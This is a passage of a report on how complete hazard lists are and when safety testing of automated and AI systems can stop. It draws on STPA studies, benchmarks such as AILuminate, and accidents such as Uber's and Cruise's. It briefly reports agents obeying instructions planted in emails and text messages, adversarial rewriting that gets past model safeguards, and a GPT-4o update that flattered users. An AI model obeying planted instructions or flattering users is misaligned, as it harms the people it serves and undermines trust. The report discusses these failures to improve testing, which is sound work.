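Combined tests cannot replace single ones either. Four of the 16 models succeeded more often with all the hazards present than when the only hazard was a request from someone other than the user. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 56.0 per cent of the combined runs but only 45.6 per cent of the runs with that request alone. Perhaps an obviously suspicious message makes the agent more careful about the others, though the trial cannot confirm this.

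None of the 16 models would satisfy the hazard-based criterion, which requires the safeguard to hold in every test. The main safeguard in this trial was the agent's judgement, guided by written instructions. Outside controls of the kind that Doshi and colleagues propose could reduce reliance on that judgement. For example, software could block changes in any app that the task does not involve, however persuasive the request.

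Lia and Roy Dipta chose the trial's four hazards and built them by hand, without starting from a hazard analysis. In STPA terms, most of them are causes rather than hazards. For example, a friend's email suggesting a different password is one possible cause of a hazard, which is that the account ends up with a password the user did not choose. An agent could also cause this by mistyping. The researchers acknowledge that they left out leaks of sensitive information and requests from other AI agents. Doshi and colleagues' analysis started from the danger of such leaks, so even a trial of this size can miss a hazard that a small analysis found.

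### One hazard, many routes

The same trial measured within-hazard coverage. Agents lost 3.6 per cent of their earlier successes when instructions were planted in an email, but 24.3 per cent when they were planted in a text message. A tester who used only emails would have recorded about a seventh of the loss found with text messages. For requests from someone other than the user, the route made almost no difference (46.8 per cent by email and 46.0 per cent by text message). Testers could not easily have guessed beforehand which hazard was sensitive to the route.

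In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in three safety benchmarks for agents, using four simulated environments from each. They had a language model turn a benchmark's test cases into short safety rules, such as confirming a recipient before sending money, and kept a small set that prevented every unsafe action in that benchmark. They then generated new cases, gave the agent the rules, and counted how often it still acted unsafely.

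The new cases did not involve attackers. In one kind, a search returns several matching people and the agent picks one without asking. In another, the agent uses an account number from an earlier step that has since gone out of date. Even with all the rules in place, agents acted unsafely in more than 20 per cent of the new cases.

The figure is a share of the cases that one generator produced, so it does not show that the benchmarks cover 80 per cent of all dangers. Another generator might produce an easier or harder set. The figure also includes cases in which the agent had a suitable rule but did not follow it. The main results come from small models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and another language model judged which actions were unsafe. Still, Chen and colleagues found more uncovered cases as they generated more tests, which is a good reason not to stop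 testing just because a system passes a benchmark.

### AILuminate, a hazard list in wide use

AILuminate is probably the closest thing to a shared hazard list for chatbots. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released version 1.0 in December 2024. It has 12 categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
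- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialized advice on subjects such as health, law, finance and elections.

The benchmark's categories are kinds of harmful content rather than states of a particular system, which is what STPA means by hazards. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, an average of 1,000 per category, and developers can practise on another 12,000. A set of specially trained language models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

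The system under test then receives one of five grades. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1 per cent of responses to break the rules. The others compare the system with a reference built from smaller, openly available models. "Very Good" means fewer than half as many bad responses as the reference, and "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many. These grades help buyers compare products, but they differ from hazard-based adequacy because a system can be "Good" while its safeguards fail regularly, if the reference produces bad responses at a similar rate.

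The overall grade also averages over hazards. A system could give 11 bad responses out of 12,000, all of them about self-harm, and still be below the 0.1 per cent limit. Its failure rate on the roughly 1,000 self-harm prompts would be about 1.1 per cent. MLCommons also grades each category separately, and those grades are the relevant ones for a hazard-based decision. Even 1,000 responses without a failure show only that the failure rate for similar prompts is probably below 0.3 per cent.

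MLCommons acknowledges that version 1.0 of the benchmark tests only single exchanges of text, not long conversations, images or agents that act on a user's behalf, and that the judging models can make mistakes. A good grade therefore means only that the test found few problems. The dose assistant could answer every health prompt acceptably and still cause an overdose by misreading a patient's record, because the benchmark's prompts do not include patient records.

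In October 2025, MLCommons published early results from a version of AILuminate that adds adversarial prompting, in which the tester rewrites a request to get past a model's safeguards. Safety scores fell by an average of about 20 percentage points for text models and about 25 for models that also accept images. Both tests used the same list of hazards, so gaps in the list cannot explain the fall. The ordinary prompts did not represent all the ways a user might ask for the same harmful thing. Anyone who uses AILuminate as a stopping rule should therefore say whether a pass covers only ordinary users or also attackers.

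### Explaining where the list came from

Readers can judge a hazard list better if they know how its writers produced it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius notes that some leading AI developers mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage serious risks. As of September 2025, none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. He recommends that developers name or describe their method in these frameworks so that outsiders can better assess the companies' claims about risk.

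He also proposes using STPA to cross-check safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. An analyst would take each loss scenario from an STPA and look for the part of the safety case that deals with it. For instance, if a scenario describes staff who lack the authority to shut a model down, the safety case should specify who has that authority. A scenario with no matching claim points to a gap in the argument. When the system changes, the analyst can use the matches between scenarios and claims to find which claims need revision.

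Mylius concedes that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He suggests a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their results with the company's existing list, and record the cost and any new hazards. This would be more informative than another worked example because it would show whether the method adds anything to what a company already knows. The pilot would be more useful still if the team turned the new hazards into tests and reported how many the system failed.

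### The overdose hazard, from list to verdict

The dose assistant example shows what the missing half of these trials would involve. The first hazard on its list is that an order above the patient's maximum safe dose is approved. The STPA and the fault tree have already identified several causes of this hazard, which a tester could turn into five groups of 300 cases.

| Group | What the tester sets up | Expected result |
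|---|---|---|
| 1. Kidney decline | creatinine has doubled overnight, the record contains no diagnosis, and a physician asks for a dose | the assistant recommends a dose within the patient's reduced maximum |
| 2. Direct overdose | the tester enters an order above the maximum, in some cases by only 5 per cent | the dose check blocks it |
| 3. Wrong weight | the record gives pounds as kilograms, and the tester orders a drug whose dose depends on weight | the dose check blocks it |
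| 4. Override | the tester orders the standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys and overrides the warning | a second person stops the order |
| 5. Daily total | each dose is within the limit for a single dose, but the day's total is too high | the dose check blocks it |

Group 5 comes from the scenario in which a physician mistakes a daily dose for the dose per injection. Suppose the patient should receive 300 milligrams a day, divided into three injections, but the physician orders 300 milligrams three times a day. A check that only compares single doses with a limit of 400 milligrams would approve this order, which totals 900 milligrams a day.

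The tester also needs 300 matching records for group 1 with normal creatinine, which brings the total to 1,800 cases. The assistant should recommend the usual dose for these patients. Without these records, an assistant that halved every dose would appear to handle kidney decline very well.

Pharmacists should work out the correct maximum for each case without using the dose check's table of limits. If that table contains a mistake and the tester relies on it too, the check will approve an overdose and the test will record a pass. The tester should also use the system's logs to confirm that the assistant received the new creatinine value. If it didn't, the fault is in the record system rather than the assistant's reasoning, and the hospital needs to know which to fix.

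The pass rule could have two parts:

- No order above the maximum stands approved in any case. Whenever the assistant recommends too much in group 1, the tester enters that dose to see whether the check blocks it.
- The assistant recommends too much in at most 3 of the 300 cases in group 1, and every one of those cases goes to a pharmacist for review.

The second part allows a few mistakes because a language model will probably make some, and the dose check is there to catch them. The hospital should set the limit of three before testing, or it may be tempted to choose a number that the assistant has already met. Three mistakes in 300 would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

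The hospital as described so far would fail groups 3 and 4, because the dose check has no second source for the weight and nobody countersigns an override. After fixing both, it would have to run all the groups again in case the changes had caused problems elsewhere. If that run found no failures, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that each safeguard fails in less than 1 per cent of cases like those in its group.

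The hospital should publish the verdict together with a statement of what it did not test:

- children, and drugs that are missing from the dose check's table
- most combinations of causes, such as a wrong weight in a patient whose kidneys are also failing
- physicians at work, since testers entered the orders
- anyone who deliberately tries to mislead the assistant
- later versions of the model or of its instructions
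- other hazards, including the missing antidote and leaks of patient records.

Some of these gaps would take little time to close. A tester could spend an afternoon adding 300 cases with two causes at once, apart from the pharmacists' work. Tests with real physicians would take much longer, and the hospital might reasonably run a small trial before wider use. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital has to repeat the 600 cases that depend on the assistant's answers. The 1,200 cases in groups 2 to 5 remain valid as long as nobody has changed the dose check, the record system or the approval procedure.

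## How complete hazard lists prove to be when compared

Since nobody knows all the hazards a system has, researchers judge how complete a hazard list is by asking separate groups to analyse the same system and comparing their lists. Two complete lists would contain the same hazards, so an entry on only one list is either a false alarm or a hazard the other group missed.

### Two workshops at one clinic

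In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) made this comparison at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Pharmacists there regularly test how quickly each patient's blood clots and adjust the dose.

One group used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail and scores each failure for severity and likelihood. The other group used the structured what-if technique, a quicker form of guided brainstorming. For example, the facilitators asked what would happen if nobody obtained the list of patients for the clinic. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such a method before. Both workshops took place on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram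 of the clinic's tasks.

| | What-if list | FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The number of matched entries differs slightly between the two lists because one broad entry could match several narrow ones. A partial match might pair a failure to notice a patient's special requirements with a failure to notice that the patient needs transport. Even counting partial matches, more than half of the entries on each list had no match on the other.

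Some of the unmatched risks were serious. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all, including recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who miss appointments. Yet nine of the ten participants believed their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, so a team's confidence in its list is poor evidence that the list is complete.

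Agreement also varied by step. For the blood test, each group listed five risks, and four of them matched fully. For scheduling appointments, one group listed five risks and the other listed 13, and none matched fully.

Potts and colleagues then compared both lists with what the service already knew from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and board meetings. Communication with other services, particularly family doctors, was known to be a key problem, but both groups largely missed it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. Neither considered that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record each patient carries.

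Potts and colleagues mainly blame the task diagram, which covered only the steps under the service's own control. The most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services. Both groups worked from the same diagram, so they shared its omissions. The dose assistant's analysts could make the same mistake if their control structure covered only the hospital and left out the family doctor who continues the prescription.

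The study's groups were small, and almost everyone wanted more time. The FMEA workshop lasted six hours, which is shorter than experts often recommend, and the what-if workshop lasted only two. Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first.

Most of the entries are also causes rather than hazards in the STPA sense. Both groups would presumably have agreed that a patient might receive too much warfarin. The disagreement therefore matters most for the stricter versions of the hazard-based criterion, which require a test of every loss scenario. A team that tests only the short list of hazards formally avoids the disagreement, but it still has to know how an overdose could happen to choose its tests.

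### Two teams and the missed doses

The two groups at the clinic used different methods, which might explain why their lists differed. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams that used the same method. The teams came from two hospitals in one English NHS trust, and each applied FMEA to the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams mapped the process in similar ways. But Potts and colleagues report that few risks appeared on both lists, and that the teams rated the severity of those risks differently.

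Shebl and colleagues checked the lists against the trust's incident reports. Over three years, 22 reports met their criteria, and 13 of them described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven described missed doses and two described prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Neither team had listed missed doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often.

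With only 22 incidents, the true share of unlisted failures could plausibly be from a fifth to two-thirds. The omission of missed doses is still revealing because staff had reported them and so knew they happened. STPA might have prevented this omission by prompting the teams to consider missing actions, as it did with the dose assistant's missing antidote.

Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 other health professionals to review the lists. Only three replied, all consultants, but one quickly pointed out that the teams had overlooked allergy checks and the recording of a patient's weight and age. Independent reviewers can help, but hospitals may struggle to recruit them.

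A hazard on the list may still go untested. FMEA teams usually rank failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard the failure is to detect. Shebl and colleagues object that these scores are only rankings, so multiplying them is meaningless. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 for each of the others gets 192, and so does one that scores 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detection. Raising each severity score by one point takes the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. A team that tested only failures scoring above 220 would then test the first and drop the second, even though the second has a severity score of 9 and the first has 4.

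### Long lists and complete lists

Hazard lists vary widely in length, even for similar treatments. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 hazard analyses of radiotherapy. The ones that applied FMEA to radiosurgery, which aims intense radiation at a small target, listed from 99 to 409 failures. In one study, three hospitals listed 135, 104 and 146 failures.

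Some of this variation reflects real differences between hospitals, and some reflects how finely each team divided its entries, as with the driverless shuttle's 3,000 scenarios. A method can also lengthen a list automatically. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Four unsafe versions of each action make 80 unsafe control actions, and four scenarios for each of those make 320 scenarios. Researchers who want to know what a list has missed therefore have to match its entries with those of another list. This is slow, which probably explains why few have done it.

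### STPA against other methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. They divided 21 students into three equal groups. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group derived and sorted them into types, such as a missing input or a wrong output.

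| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of all types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but part of its lead over FMEA came from extra time. The groups reported 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took 23 per cent longer. The shares of requirements add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement found by two groups was counted twice. The figures therefore show which method produced the most entries but not how much the lists overlapped. The column for types gives a better measure of gaps. On average, groups that used STPA missed 30 per cent of the types that anyone found with any of the three methods.

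The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, and each method's average rests on only three group sessions. Later studies compared analysts' results with a benchmark, a list of risks treated as the correct answers. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compares STPA with two other methods that treat work as a whole system. STPA again identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity, meaning agreement with the benchmark. Their reliability, meaning whether the same analyst gets the same results on repeating the analysis, was no better, so even one person's list can change from one attempt to the next. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

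McCormack, Read and Hulme found in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* that STPA had the highest hit rate of four methods. However, only one analyst used each method, so the analyst's skill may explain the result. Scoring against a benchmark also counts a real hazard as a false alarm if the experts who wrote the answer key overlooked it.

Combining several people's lists seems to help more reliably than changing the method. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, report high validity for another method when they pooled the participants' analyses. Pooling helps because one analyst can find hazards that another misses. If five analysts each find 40 per cent of the hazards independently, together they should find 92 per cent. But if a quarter of the hazards lie outside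 everyone's experience, the pooled list can't contain more than 75 per cent of the total.

### The FAA's evaluation of STPA

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more realistic trial, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, ICAO and the European and Brazilian aviation regulators learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the usual safety assessments. They did not see records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service until afterwards.

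One of the systems was software that shuts down an engine if it is stuck at high thrust on the ground. The obvious unsafe control action is to shut down an engine in flight, which could happen if the software mistakenly detects a landing. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, a set of slides by vanHoudt and Thomas, lists three catastrophic design flaws that STPA identified. In one, both engines shut down if a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The shutdown results from an interaction between three systems, without any component failing.

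The withheld records showed that software of this kind had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018. Nobody was hurt. After the 2018 event, the crew could not restart the engines on the runway, and maintenance staff found no failed component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those found using STPA.

This is impressive evidence that STPA can find dangerous flaws that certification has missed. It is weaker evidence about how many flaws STPA misses, because the comparison favours STPA. If the standard methods catch a flaw, engineers normally fix it before the aircraft enters service, so it never causes an event. The remaining events come from flaws that the standard methods missed, so the comparison leaves out flaws that those methods would catch and STPA would miss.

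The conclusions also rest on a survey of the participants, not on a count of hazards found and missed. All agreed that STPA would produce important safety insights beyond those of current processes. Fewer, 69 per cent, said it would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice, while 6 per cent said it would not and 25 per cent gave no answer. These percentages fit 16 respondents, of whom 11 said yes. No comparison group spent the same time learning and applying a different method.

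John Thomas, the evaluation's lead author, co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and helped develop the method. His co-author, Van Houdt, was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. They note that an STPA published in 2014 had already found the flaws in similar engine software, which later became a case study. At least one of them therefore probably knew what there was to find and could have unintentionally steered the exercise. A trial would be more convincing if people with no stake in STPA ran it on systems whose flaws the instructors did not know.

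An earlier US Nuclear Regulatory Commission project with the same lead author also relied heavily on participants' opinions. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff used STPA to discover real design flaws that other teams had overlooked. But the staff also said they lacked a good understanding of what affects the quality of an STPA and enough knowledge to judge test cases derived from a hazard analysis, both of which hazard-based adequacy requires.

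### Hazard lists drafted by language models

Analysts increasingly use language models to draft hazard lists. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes the usual division of labour, in which the model supplies "breadth and recall" and the engineer supplies judgement. Tests from 2025 and 2026 only partly support this.

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from the car industry's hazard analyses, tests how well nine leading models describe and rate hazards that arise when a car produces drive force that nobody requested. The models wrote plausible hazards but were unreliable at classifying the risk. They left out details of the driving situation and misjudged how easily a driver could regain control. Asking them to reason step by step helped little on most tasks.

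A tester needs the missing details to turn "the car accelerates unexpectedly" into a specific test, such as "the car accelerates from rest at a zebra crossing while a pedestrian is in front of it". *SAFARI* also covers only this one malfunction, which the researchers chose in advance, so the results do not show whether a model would have identified it unprompted.

Martins, da Silva and colleagues, in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract losses, hazards and safety constraints from documents that describe how an aviation system will operate. The model found 81 per cent of the items in the reference analyses, and 80 per cent of the items it produced were correct. Missing about a fifth of the items would be a serious gap in a list used to decide when testing may stop. The 81 per cent figure may also be too high, because 99 of the 134 documents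 in the data set were AI-generated. To the extent that the test relied on those documents, it measured only how well the model matched another model's output.

Both studies score a model against an existing list, so a model gets no credit for finding a real hazard missing from that list and no penalty for repeating the list's omissions. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) has a similar weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. They judged generated accidents by their similarity to past events, although an accident can be plausible without resembling any of them.

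Different models may also overlook the same things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with human experts at reviewing research papers on microbes and cancer. When asked for a paper's limitations, the models tended to give similar answers, while the experts gave different and complementary ones. The study did not involve hazards, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, such as GPT-5. If the same is true of hazards, asking three models for a list would add much less than asking three people.

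Models can still add to what people find. In the same study, GPT-5 caught three errors in the presentation of results that the human evaluator had missed, but missed others that the human had caught. Writing their own list before seeing the model's draft would be a sensible way for people to avoid repeating its omissions. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which concerns medical devices, sets such tools the suitably modest aim of improving coverage and showing reviewers what remains uncertain, rather than proving that the list is complete.

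### Estimating how many hazards both lists miss

Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake probably contains many fish they have not caught.

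Suppose a system has N hazards and the first team lists a of them. The second team works independently and lists b, of which m are also on the first list. The first list should then contain about the same share of the second team's hazards as of all hazards:

m/b = a/N, so N = ab/m.

For the warfarin clinic, a is 61 and b is 72. If every partial match counts as a full one, 30 of the risks on the FMEA list also appear on the what-if list. The estimate is 61 × 72/30, or about 146 risks. The two lists together contain 61 + 72 − 30 = 103 risks, so by this estimate about 43 are on neither list.

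The answer depends heavily on what counts as a match.

| How partial matches count | Shared risks | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| as full matches | 30 | 146 | 43 |
| as half matches | 23 | 191 | 81 |
| not at all | 16 | 275 | 158 |

Potts and colleagues estimated a total of 190 risks, counting partial matches as half and using a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by nearly 50 in either direction.

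All these estimates assume that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious and others are obscure to everyone. Suppose a system has 100 familiar hazards and 100 unfamiliar ones, and each team finds 60 of the familiar hazards but only 5 of the unfamiliar ones. Each list then has 65 entries. By chance, the teams would share about 36 hazards, nearly all of them familiar. The formula gives a total of 65 × 65/36, or about 117 hazards, instead of 200. That would leave about 23 hazards on neither list, instead of the actual 106 or so.

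A hazard that neither team could have found doesn't affect the estimate. The warfarin groups' diagram left out other services, so the figure of 190 omits most risks that arise between services. Lists from two similar language models could be even more misleading. If each model listed 60 hazards and they shared 50, the formula would give a total of 72, with only two left to find.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on software and the other on patients, their lists will overlap very little, which will inflate the estimate even if the two lists together are nearly complete. False alarms also raise it. The two warfarin groups used different methods, which may have led them to different risks. Small overlap is therefore good evidence that at least one list has gaps, but large overlap is only weak evidence that both are complete.

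### Estimating how often a new kind of incident will occur

A hospital with a long record of incidents can use a different estimate, the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The hospital sorts the incidents into types and counts how many are the only one of their type. Dividing that number by the total number of incidents gives the approximate chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If 6 of 200 incidents are the only one of their type, the estimated chance is 3 per cent.

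This works because the next incident should be about as likely to be a new type as the last one was. If the 200 incidents arrived in random order, the last would have been a new type only if no other incident shared its type. Six of the 200 are the only incidents of their type, so the chance that one of them came last is 6 in 200.

This estimate would be useful in a case like the antibiotic study. Nine of the 22 incidents were of types missing from the teams' lists, but the trust could have added those types, missed doses and wrong routes, as soon as it noticed them. Its list would then have covered every incident so far, and the Good-Turing estimate would have applied to the types still missing.

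The estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the incidents. Many more will be unique if each drug has its own type than if every wrong dose counts as one type. The number of unique incidents is also usually small, so chance affects it strongly, and the hospital could easily have recorded three or ten instead of six. The method also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which may not be true after a vendor replaces the model.

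Incident records are selective. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios* draws on a voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents, and the researchers warn that its reports favour hazards that people noticed and survived, so catastrophic events are under-represented.

### When rare catastrophes escape both estimates

Neither estimate takes severity into account. The 43 risks missing from the warfarin lists might all be minor paperwork errors, or one of them might kill a patient. Restricting the calculation to serious risks would help in principle, but it leaves too few risks for an estimate. The FMEA group gave its top rating to 12 risks, and the what-if group picked out three as most important. The two selections had no full match, so m is zero and the simple formula gives no answer.

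Neither estimate accounts for a rare catastrophic hazard if it has not yet caused a recorded incident and neither team would think of it. For the dose assistant, an example might be an overnight software update that swaps the units for a single drug on every ward. The hospital's records would contain no such incident, and a team that had left the vendor out of its diagram would be unlikely to list this hazard. It would therefore affect neither the overlap between the lists nor the number of unique incidents.

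Some catastrophic hazards appear in records before they cause serious harm, because milder versions of them are common. For example, a nurse who catches a tenfold overdose before giving it may report the error. The estimates are much more useful for these hazards, as long as staff report near misses.

A single hospital's records will nearly always be too short to reveal hazards that have no milder versions. At the rate of use in Yuksel's European hospital, one hospital would need more than 80 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a hazard that arises once in a million uses. A hundred similar hospitals using the same system and pooling their reports would need about ten months.

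## What accidents and failed releases show about hazard lists

When two teams' hazard lists differ, some of the hazards that appear on only one list may be false alarms. An accident is stronger evidence that a hazard is real, because the hazard has caused harm. Five well-documented events involving automated systems each had a different kind of gap.

| Event | Kind of gap | What the developers had considered | What was missing |
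|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | missing hazard | pedestrians at crosswalks | pedestrians who cross elsewhere |
| Cruise driverless taxi, San Francisco, 2023 | missing sequence | what the car should do after a collision | a collision that leaves a person under the car |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | unrepresentative test | a flight-control function that activates by mistake | the sensor failure and alerts that came with it |
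| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | known hazard left off the test list | a model that flatters its users | a release test that measured flattery |
| Waymo driverless taxis, San Francisco, 2025 | interaction at scale | one car at a dark traffic signal | a whole fleet that needs help at once |

Sorting the events this way takes some judgement because the companies have not published complete hazard lists. An outsider has to infer what was on them from the systems' designs, the tests and the staff training.

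### A missing hazard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

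The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. Even within the system's limits on braking, it could have stopped in less than half that distance. But the system kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object and later to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

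Uber's automated driving system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit a pedestrian.

People at Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard, but the design did not account for them. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests on public roads. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, which may explain why nobody applied this knowledge to the software.

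Covering more situations would probably have helped, because a tester who sorts pedestrians by where they cross will soon try one in the middle of a block. But the system could have passed a single test of that kind. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk as long as it classified the person as a pedestrian throughout, and it might have done so for a dummy without a bicycle. The tester would also have needed to vary what the person was carrying.

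Driving more miles could not replace such tests. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times and must have encountered many jaywalkers there and on similar routes, but those encounters could help only if someone checked whether the system had interpreted them correctly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. In STPA terms, she was the safeguard, and Uber had reasons to doubt that its operators were reliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the videos infrequently. During the same period, it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

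Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking during its tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

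An attentive operator and independent brakes protect against many dangers, including some that nobody has listed. A team that doubts its hazard list is complete should therefore test these general safeguards especially thoroughly, and think hard before removing one. In the hospital, a pharmacist who reviews every unusual order could catch an error that the dose assistant's analysts did not foresee.

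### A missing sequence

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

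Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to make collisions safer by getting the car out of traffic. The software chose between pulling over and stopping at once according to what the car had hit, where and how hard. Cruise had therefore considered what a car should do after hitting a pedestrian, but the software misread this collision. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

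1. The woman was lying so low and close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
2. The software concluded that she had hit the side of the car instead of the front.
3. It treated the collision as less severe and chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on.

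By this account, the dragging required both the misread collision and the map error. An analyst could draw them as two events under an AND gate in a fault tree. If the car had been in an inner lane, the misread collision alone would have been enough.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. A hazard analysis limited to component failures would therefore have missed the problem. Analysts using STPA ask when a command would be dangerous, and "pull over while a person is under the car" is a natural answer, though that entry is much easier to write after the accident.

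It is unclear whether Cruise had this entry on its list. Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems, and the law firm that investigated the company's response did not examine Cruise's safety processes either. After suspending Cruise's permit, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to demonstrate changes to its hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

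Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such a crash. He argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The staff were talking after the accident, so their words do not prove that anyone had rejected the scenario beforehand, but the attitude would be a bad guide for choosing tests. Cars rarely throw someone into the next lane, but people can also end up under a car after tripping or falling off a bicycle.

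Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. He also suggests that the car wait briefly for remote staff. In this case they connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. This rule protects people however they ended up under the car, so it works even if the analyst has missed some of the sequences of events that could put them there. The drawback is that cars would block traffic more often.

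Input-space coverage might not have done better. Suppose a tester sorts collisions by four sides of the car and two types of object (a person or a vehicle), which makes eight cells. Hitting an upright dummy with the front bumper would cover the relevant cell, and the software would probably have passed because its sensors could have seen the dummy clearly. Splitting the four cells for people by posture (upright or on the ground) would bring the total to 12 and could expose the fault, but a tester who thought of posture could just as easily have added it to a hazard list.

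Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem either. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

### An unrepresentative test

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died. MCAS was conventional software, but AI testing could just as easily fall short in the same way.

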